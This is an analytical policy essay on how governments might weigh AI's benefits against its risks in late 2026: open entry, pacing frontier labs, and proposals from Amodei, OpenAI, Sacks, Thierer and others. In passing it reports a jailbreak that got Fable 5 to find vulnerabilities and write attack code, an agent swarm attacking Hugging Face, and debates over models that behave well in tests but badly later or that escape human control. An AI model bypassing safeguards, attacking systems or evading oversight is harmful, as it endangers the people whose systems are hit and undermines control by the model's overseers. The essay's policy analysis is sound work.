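# Many AI developers or more caution: weighing the gains from AI against its risks when no one knows how far it will go

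## The trade-off, the developers and the meaning of deep uncertainty

Governments hope artificial intelligence (AI) will raise productivity, make services cheaper and speed up medical and scientific research. They generally want many firms to build and use it, since competition tends to lower prices and widen choice. But AI also helps criminals break into computer systems, and several heads of the largest AI companies warn that humans could lose control of it altogether. Experts disagree widely about how capable AI will become, so governments writing rules for it have to decide how much benefit to give up for protection against harms whose size nobody knows.

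The United States is close to making that decision. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and AI bills are already circulating. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. President Donald Trump objects to anything that might hinder the industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

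All of these proposals face the difficulty that the same model is often both useful and dangerous. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), a report from Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then built a filter that recognises such requests and passes them to an older model. The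 company says the filter stops the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. The government lifted the order, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

It is hard to judge whether the three-week suspension was worth it, because no one can count any attacks it prevented or easily measure the value of the work customers could not do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the exposed vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, though any company has reason to play down a flaw in its product. The company's wider objection is harder to dismiss. If no model resists every jailbreak, a government that withdrew a model whenever someone found a jailbreak would soon allow no new models.

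Caution can also put a firm at a disadvantage. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its strongest models while it tightened their safety and security, which it says came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also says it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A company of its size can survive a pause, but a start-up with eight months of cash might not. A rule that imposed the same delay on both could drive out the smaller firm, and whatever it would have built would be lost.

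### Who builds AI and who uses it

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. The best-known developers are the frontier labs, which train some of the most capable models. In the United States these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The heads of all five signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September, as did the head of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of the industry depends on.

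The labs are close to one another in capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the gap between American labs seldom exceeds a few months and that their lead over Chinese models is usually no longer than six to twelve, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He was arguing that Anthropic's six-week delay was a large sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the gap as small. Still, long leads must be hard to keep when Google can release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

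Makers of open-weight models let anyone download a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and then run and modify the model on their own machines. Prominent makers include the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, with its Kimi models, and Alibaba, with Qwen. The June order took effect quickly because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied. Anthropic says its own tests found that Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order removed this ability from Anthropic's customers, but anyone could still get it by switching to another model.

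The US government's main hold over Chinese developers is the supply of chips. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, 75,000 of them for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the approved model. Members of Congress are now trying to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips.

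Many smaller firms fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further on the documents of one trade, such as contracts, X-ray reports or insurance claims. A firm that changes a model substantially in this way is also a developer, and how a law defines a substantial change determines whether a company of ten people has the same duties as Google.

Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use in a product, service or workplace, far outnumber developers. A bank that screens transactions with a purchased model is a deployer, and so is a town hall with a chatbot. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it referred to a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, 2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so the figure probably describes the reach of the company's products more than use of that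 model, but it gives a sense of how many people one developer's decision can affect.

Some companies hold several of these roles at once. Amazon trains its own Nova models and sells access to other developers' models through Bedrock, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Its researchers also wrote the report that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market. Developers also move into their customers' businesses. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it built faster with Claude's help. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

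### The number of developers, the speed of the frontier and the breadth of use

AI policy can adjust at least three things: how many firms build AI, how fast the most capable models advance, and how widely people use the models that exist. People often argue as if the only choice were between less AI and more.

The main proposal in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would change only the speed of AI development. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the frontier to slow down. He is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. He asks for a law requiring a lab that has trained a markedly more capable model to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version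 on itself, with an exemption for safety research. If Congress passed only that rule and it worked, the frontier would advance more slowly, but no firm would have to leave the market, and a hospital that drafts discharge letters with today's models could continue as before.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would mainly affect the number of developers. Under the framework she released in October, which is not yet a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Every company would need approval again after ten years. Once chartered, a lab could do research as fast as before, although high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear whether a firm that fine-tunes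 a model for dentists would need a charter.

The June order, by contrast, reduced use by removing two models from the market. It did not change the number of labs or affect Anthropic's older models. It may also have slowed frontier development slightly, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too.

Keeping the three quantities separate clears up some apparent contradictions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, praise competition for driving progress, giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power. They also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These views are compatible because the first concerns the number of developers and the second concerns the frontier. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, but even that would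 leave every existing model in use. The three quantities do affect one another. More labs may mean a faster race, and wider use brings in money that pays for the next model. But these are claims about cause and effect that need evidence, and people who merge the quantities take them for granted.

### Transformative AI and three kinds of ignorance

How much this matters depends on what AI becomes. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use nearly the same definition and assume there is a real possibility that such AI will arrive within ten years. Because the definition is about effects on the world, a model that could pass every university exam would not be transformative if little changed as a result.

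*How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes transformative systems from "really good LLMs" (large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) by two abilities. Transformative systems can pursue a goal sensibly over long periods, and they can learn from experience in a way that reliably improves later performance. The essay's writer guessed that systems with both abilities would first appear between 2029 and 2035, but would not have been surprised by a much earlier or later date. The gap in the first ability has since narrowed, as AP describes the frontier models of December 2026 as solving complex, multistep problems on their own. Expert forecasts for the remaining advances still differ by decades.

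Decision theorists have names for several forms of not knowing. The American economist Frank Knight made the basic distinction in 1921. Under *risk*, a person knows the odds. For example, someone who buys one of a hundred raffle tickets has a one in a hundred chance of winning the prize. Under *uncertainty*, a person knows what may happen but not how likely it is. The buyer of a used car with no service history knows that it may break down this year but has no good basis for putting the chance at 5% rather than 50%.

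*Deep uncertainty* is a state in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. A family deciding whether to emigrate to a country where none of them has lived might face it. They cannot list everything that might happen there or say how likely each thing on their list is, and they disagree about whether a higher income makes up for seeing the grandparents once a year.

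Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, calls much the same condition "great uncertainty" and gives three reasons why AI policy falls under it. First, people do not agree on what counts as AI, so policymakers cannot define the problem or list their options. Second, AI systems find patterns that their designers did not intend, and nobody can test them in every setting, so even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Third, the technology changes faster than legislators can act, so their rules may be out of date by the time they take effect. Nordström was writing about narrow systems in public offices, before ChatGPT. Her argument carries over to frontier models fairly easily, because their makers know even less in advance about what they will be used for.

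Some prominent people do attach odds to disaster. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI going "really, really badly", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette. But a Russian roulette player can count the chambers and work out the odds, which makes it a case of risk in Knight's sense. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement with no record of past trials behind it. His November essay rejects the idea that disaster has a fixed probability, as in a dice roll, and argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If he is right, the odds depend partly on policy, so a government cannot treat them as given when it chooses one.

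People also disagree about values. Altman calls the question of how much smarter than people AI should become "a very deep question" for society, and laboratory measurements will not answer it.

Not every question about AI involves deep uncertainty. Engineers can measure how often a filter stops a known jailbreak, and insurers may in time price the risk from attacks that get through. The deep uncertainty is about what later models will be able to do, what people will do with them, and how much danger is acceptable in return for the gains. Nordström uses a classification from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty that can be reduced over time from those that can't. More information can settle questions about the state of the world, but it helps much less with disputes about values or about what is possible at all.

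### Acting early and acting late

Waiting for better knowledge about a technology makes the technology harder to change, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its direction easily but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

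California's legislature tried to act early by passing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Hyperdimensional opposed the bill. Its writer had suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but was not confident about when the threat would come or what it would look like. The bill would have written into statute thresholds based on the computation used in training, which the writer considered out of date even before the veto. Laws are hard to revise once firms and agencies have organised around them, so a wrong guess stays in force.

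The writer had publicly promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their answers and catch their own mistakes. When OpenAI released o1, a model that could do this, the writer's view of the danger changed, and a year later the essay endorsed SB 53, California's successor bill. Waiting produced knowledge in this case because the warning sign came before any catastrophe, but nothing guarantees that order.

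The AI industry is already becoming entrenched. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over a personal scandal, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, and Trump lobbied its board to take him back. A president who believes the industry drives the stock market will find it harder each year to restrain it. Winter and Bullock add that a state needs years to build the agencies and expertise to govern transformative AI, so a government that waits until the need is obvious will start too late. AI may also become harder to inspect as it improves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

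One reader responded to the Hyperdimensional essay with a political version of the same worry. The essay forecasts that AI politics will grow coarser and more populist as the effects spread. By the time a government is certain which law it needs, it may therefore be unable to pass it. The essay recommends "no regrets" policies, measures worth having whether or not transformative AI arrives.

The debate over this dilemma in December 2026 has three broad positions. Supporters of open entry would let anyone build and release models, encourage fast adoption, and deal with harms as they appear, mostly under existing law. Amodei and others want a legal limit on the speed or conduct of all frontier labs at once, so that no lab falls behind by being careful. Winter and Bullock argue for readiness to regulate, which means avoiding overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information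 channels and legal powers a government would need to act.

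## The case for open entry and fast adoption

Supporters of open entry, who would let firms release AI models without asking the government first, disagree about how powerful AI will become, so a better forecast would not settle for all of them whether to allow it.

### Who wants open entry, and what they expect of AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues from a principle he calls "permissionless innovation". He thinks society does better when inventors do not need approval before they create something. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach because inventors must first show that a product is safe. According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and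 would use targeted laws against specific abuses. His argument does not depend on AI staying weak. When he took up the risk of human extinction in a 2023 study for R Street, he looked to professional bodies and other non-governmental groups to set norms and coordinate across borders.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument on a forecast that AI will change the economy deeply, but over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They argue that after a better model is invented, companies must still build useful products with it and people must change how they work. Benefits and harms mostly arise at these later stages, in their view, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not have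 sudden effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) applies this argument even to AI that improves its own design, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour a much larger role for government than Thierer does. They support safety regulation of particular industries, transparency requirements and public investment in defences, but oppose licences for models and restrictions on open-weight ones. A legal reviewer on Jotwell adds that their argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes.

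David Sacks was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs his council of science and technology advisers. He takes the possibility of superintelligence more seriously than the Princeton pair do. In May 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, he called job losses and an AI beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about" but saw no evidence to justify the level of alarm. In a clip that circulated this December, he worried that a lab might train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions.

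Sacks fears censorship more than anything else Washington might do. On a podcast in November he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department and make developers satisfy its officials about "disinformation" before releasing a model. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he describes the eventual result as surveillance and censorship "turbocharged by superintelligence". He therefore sees more powerful AI as a reason to keep the government further away from it.

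The essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, also takes AI's risks seriously but opposes regulation. It accepts that people may misuse AI and that AI may act against human interests, but argues that governments would manage both risks poorly. Part of its case was that no government would seriously consider rules against AI acting on its own. That is no longer true in Washington, where members of both parties have filed an AI Kill Switch Act.

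### Why they expect openness to work

The argument starts with the people who would benefit from AI but have to go without it. Thierer (2022) sees a public interest in governing AI's dangers and an "equally compelling public interest" in developing AI and making it widely available. If a tool that spots tumours reaches hospitals a year late, some patients it would have saved will die, but nobody can name them. If the tool arrives on time and misreads a scan, the patient's family knows whom to blame. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* cites omission bias, the habit of judging harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, as one reason governments pass costly rules.

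Nuclear power is the usual warning against too much caution. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a backlash over safety is widely thought to have held it back badly. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare to regulate AI, concede some resemblance between the calls to regulate nuclear energy and those to regulate AI. But the harm a hasty release would do is just as real as the harm to patients who wait. The argument shows that delay causes losses, and their size depends on how much AI actually raises productivity and improves services.

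Supporters also doubt that any planner could pick the best uses in advance. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy, which took experiments across many industries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same path, since much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and each must learn for itself where AI helps. This is a good reason to want many deployers and many small firms that adapt models to particular trades, but it does not show that those firms need twenty frontier labs to choose from instead of five.

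On this view, most harm also comes from how people use a model. To break into a company, a criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write that employee a friendly email. A salesperson might ask for the same things. Because the requests look the same, a model strict enough to stop the criminal would also turn away the salesperson. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training.

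Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that states should punish harmful uses after the fact under general laws. He said that rules imposed in advance treat developers as "guilty until proven innocent".

Sacks relies on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that liability and market pressure already discipline them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Some evidence on this will soon come from the European Union, which from 9 December 2026 treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. However, Europe also has its AI Act, so the evidence will be about liability combined with rules set in advance, which is not what Sacks proposes.

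Slow adoption is supposed to leave time for corrections. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still use decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have good reason to be careful. A tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and flooded doctors with false alarms.

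Even outside such sensitive work, people can have access to AI and barely use it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and the share has probably grown, but the gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it is likely to persist. Slow adoption also delays the benefits, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help useful applications spread.

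Finally, a rule written too early can lock in a mistake. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of software for encryption, the scrambling of data so that outsiders cannot read it. Officials also proposed a permanent way into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Thierer cites Colorado's AI law of 2024. Governor Jared Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" as he signed it, and a year later legislators postponed it because of its costs and confusing provisions. Both mistakes were caught, so early rules are not always permanent, but firms had to plan around them in the meantime.

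Thierer goes further, saying that heavy regulation "devastated" Europe's digital economy. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, find the European evidence mixed. A more consistent finding is that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. If so, a clear law might harm a start-up less than several years of uncertainty about which law is coming.

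### The queue and the cartel

Sacks's best-known objection is to requiring approval before release. In August he attacked a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. He attributed the plan to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its backers present it as self-regulation, which Sacks calls a "total fig leaf" because the body would answer to the government and test models before release. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He says that federal regulators of medicines and aircraft take years to approve new products. On Fox Business in June he put America's lead over China at six to nine months, so even a one-year wait for approval would erase it.

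The comparison with medicines assumes a very long queue. If Chinese labs did not pause as well, each 60-to-90-day wait under Amodei's proposal would use up between about a fifth and a half of the lead Sacks estimates over them. That would be a serious loss, but much smaller than the one he describes.

Events in June give his objection better support. Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who writes Hyperdimensional, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the testing had in practice become compulsory approval. The administration cut off Fable 5, and OpenAI was reportedly limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass.

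This was the queue Sacks feared, though no law required approval. Officials who disliked approval schemes improvised one when a model frightened them. The day after the Fable order, Sacks defended the administration's position, saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", and he has described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

Narayanan and Kapoor set a higher bar for such measures when the government acts on harms it only anticipates, burdens companies for wrongs that others commit, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June order arguably did all three. Senators of both parties are negotiating a bill that would also let the government block unsafe models, but Congress would have to pass it first, and companies could challenge each decision to block a model in federal court.

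Sacks also alleges that the large labs want regulation because it would shut out competitors. He calls this regulatory capture, which means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In his account, the labs ask for rules they can afford and new entrants cannot. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, for example, a lab with billions in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would spend half its money in the first year. Thierer quotes a line from an interview with the government reformer Jennifer Pahlka: "paperwork favors the powerful." In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

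In September 2026 he added two more charges. He wrote that the labs wanted the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and that they wanted an approval process that would override product liability. If he is right, such a process would help the labs, since one that had passed the government's test could use the pass as a defence in court. He advised the leading labs simply to agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. But antitrust law can forbid rivals to agree on limiting what they produce, so such an agreement may need the waiver he opposes.

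Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in the bills it has supported. These exemptions protect a firm of ten people, but they help less once a firm grows large enough to threaten the leaders, because it then bears the full cost of the rules. Lawmakers already disagree about where to draw that line. Sacks's claim about Anthropic's motives is harder to test and matters less than he suggests, because a lab's sincerity doesn't determine whether the rules it supports are good or would ruin its competitors.

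### When the harm falls on strangers

A firm whose product hurts its own customers loses them to competitors. Competition does much less to prevent harm to outsiders, such as when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital that is not the developer's customer. That harm is an externality, and a lab that spends heavily on preventing it may lose ground to one that does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point. They write that meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They think AI can follow the same course and offer self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo took the most care and now leads the field. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence.

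That last detail makes the example awkward for Thierer and Sacks. Cruise needed a licence that regulators could take away, so the case supports supervision of AI in each industry more than it supports liability alone. By contrast, neither the market nor regulators corrected social media's recommendation systems in time, and researchers still dispute how much harm those systems cause. Liability can answer the objection when a victim can show which company's product did the damage. This will often be possible with a faulty medical tool, but much harder after a cyberattack by someone who combined several programs with a modified open-weight model.

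### When nobody could pay for the harm

A catastrophe is a bigger problem for liability, because liability works by making someone pay afterwards. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it no more from that disaster than from one that would cause $1 trillion of damage. If the disaster killed most of the victims, few would be left to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a big enough company "might take down civilization with it", and they take this as a reason to prevent any one company from becoming so powerful.

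In his 2025 testimony, Thierer wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, rather than leave this to the courts. He invited Congress to give both federal bodies more money and authority. His main demand was that the fifty states not each oversee these models separately.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks the risks may justify keeping some models off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a model gains little time. They would focus instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws at a scale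 no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders used them too, and software became safer. Against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

They acknowledge that this leaves much undone. Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they describe the government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Their answer to catastrophic misuse could be right in principle but fail if Congress doesn't fund it.

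Narayanan and Kapoor think the way organisations adopt AI guards against misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would be withdrawn, not given more responsibility. A system might behave well during tests and badly later, but they consider this an engineering problem that AI itself can help to solve. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question.

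The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It objects to setting "speculative" risks aside and to the claim that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it. Another weakness of the asteroid comparison is that measuring an asteroid does not bring it closer, whereas labs will keep building more capable systems while researchers study whether those systems are dangerous.

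The disagreement therefore comes down to whether dangerous AI will fail in small, recoverable ways before it can fail in a catastrophic one. If it will, open entry leaves time to learn, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of cautious organisations is reassuring. But their account fits hospitals better than frontier labs, because a lab can put a new model to work on building the next one the day the new model is finished, with no patients to protect and no outside regulator to satisfy. In a note to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In August 2026 they reported, based on two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research (*At a glance*, their list of essays). Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

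## The case for slowing the frontier by a rule that binds every lab

A common rule would bind every frontier lab to limits on the speed or conduct of development. Its supporters worry mainly about what happens inside the labs. They think companies should improve their models no faster than researchers can make them safe, and that no company can keep to that pace for long while its rivals move faster.

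Suppose two labs each have a new model to train and would like to spend three months on safety work first. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one waits, it falls three months behind and may lose customers and researchers to the other. Each lab may prefer that both wait and still hurry, because it cannot count on the other to wait. A law that makes both wait would remove that reason to hurry.

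Competition can also spread good practice, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This probably works for easy steps, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to work for a three-month delay, which could hurt a rival far more than losing a few recruits. Amodei admits that his method works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore also draws other labs into the race to superintelligence.

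### From the employees' letter to the November essays

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) mostly concerns which models reach the market. As Ryan (2026) summarises the plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, outside testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The state could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

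A rule about the market does little to restrain a lab that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one. In July, AI company employees addressed that problem in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), 1,324 of them signed it. It came out two days after a letter in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and more than 100 companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that the employees asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That is a smaller request than asking a government to slow the research. The signers know the models at first hand, but worried employees had more reason to sign than others did, so the number is weak evidence of opinion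 in the labs as a whole.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and asked the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a guess about models that do not yet exist, but by September 2027 we will know whether labs have built agents able to do it.

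His reasons for slowing now also explain why he did not support a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the faults that worry him. He believes that if labs used an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

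This argument could also justify waiting to slow down. If safety researchers learn more from stronger models, a month of delay may be worth more next year than now, and a country that uses up its lead over foreign rivals early will have less of it later. Amodei would have to answer that labs cannot count on recognising the critical moment when it comes, particularly if AI is speeding up the research. I find no way to check this from outside the labs, and people in them disagree.

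Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter on the AI industry that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with the essay within hours. Huang disagreed, and Washington called the matter a hoax.

On 30 November Amodei published Part 2, which turns the idea into an outline for legislation. Altman and Brockman released their statement hours later. In it, OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence that could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI also asks that labs show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

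Amodei would limit how fast a lab advances, while Altman and Brockman would also limit how capable its models may become. Under Amodei's plan, a lab that met every requirement could keep building more capable models indefinitely. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if people cannot understand it, so a lab with an excellent safety record would still have to stop at the limit. They do not give a figure for the limit or name a body that would set it.

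They suggest measuring progress towards the thresholds by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next a typical probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely words. For a text of N words to which the model assigns the probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), and a lower number is better. Anyone with the model and the text can calculate it, so the result is harder to dispute than those of most tests. But a lab can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks, the ability that makes agents dangerous, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, so regulators would still have to use their own judgment.

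OpenAI wants the requirement at the first threshold to concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It says more capable models have become harder to monitor.

### What Amodei would write into law

Amodei's five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts an existing model for dentists would have no new duties.

He would first require risk assessments earlier than most people now expect them. A lab would assess a frontier model before training it, before its own staff used it, and before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic had long supported assessments of models on sale, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a check before release would have come too late. An assessment before training is limited because the model does not yet exist, so it can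 cover only the lab's security, its training plans and what its earlier models did.

Under the testing and auditing principle, a government agency or a licensed private body would examine the models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists the main subjects as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model posed a risk society could not accept, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use. Mynavi News adds that the authorities would have to follow clear procedures. The confusion after the June order against Fable 5 shows why such procedures matter.

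Embedded evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would examine how a lab trains its models and whether it keeps its promises, as well as the finished models. In October Anthropic agreed to such an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders had previously depended on the company's own account of this speedup.

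The evaluators would also make the waiting period enforceable. A lab could not sell a new model in secret, but it could easily use it for forbidden research without anyone outside noticing.

The waiting period is Amodei's answer to recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Labs have for years used AI for routine parts of building AI, such as writing code that filters data. He calls the other extreme "full RSI", with no human involvement or understanding. He wants the law to draw a line somewhere between the two. The wait of 60 to 90 days would give people time to study a significantly more capable model before it helps build the next one.

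The 90-day wait would set a lab back by less than 90 days, because the lab could keep using its older models. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, 90 days of work with the old model would take 75 days with the new one, so the wait sets the lab back 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the wait sets the lab back 45 days. METR's estimate compares AI help with no AI help, so a single new model probably speeds up research by less than a doubling at present.

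The rule would therefore slow labs only a little now, but more as AI took over the research. Even if AI did all the work, a lab could pass it from one model to its successor only about four to six times a year. The rule is well designed to slow recursive self-improvement, but it does much less to slow the progress labs are already making with their current models.

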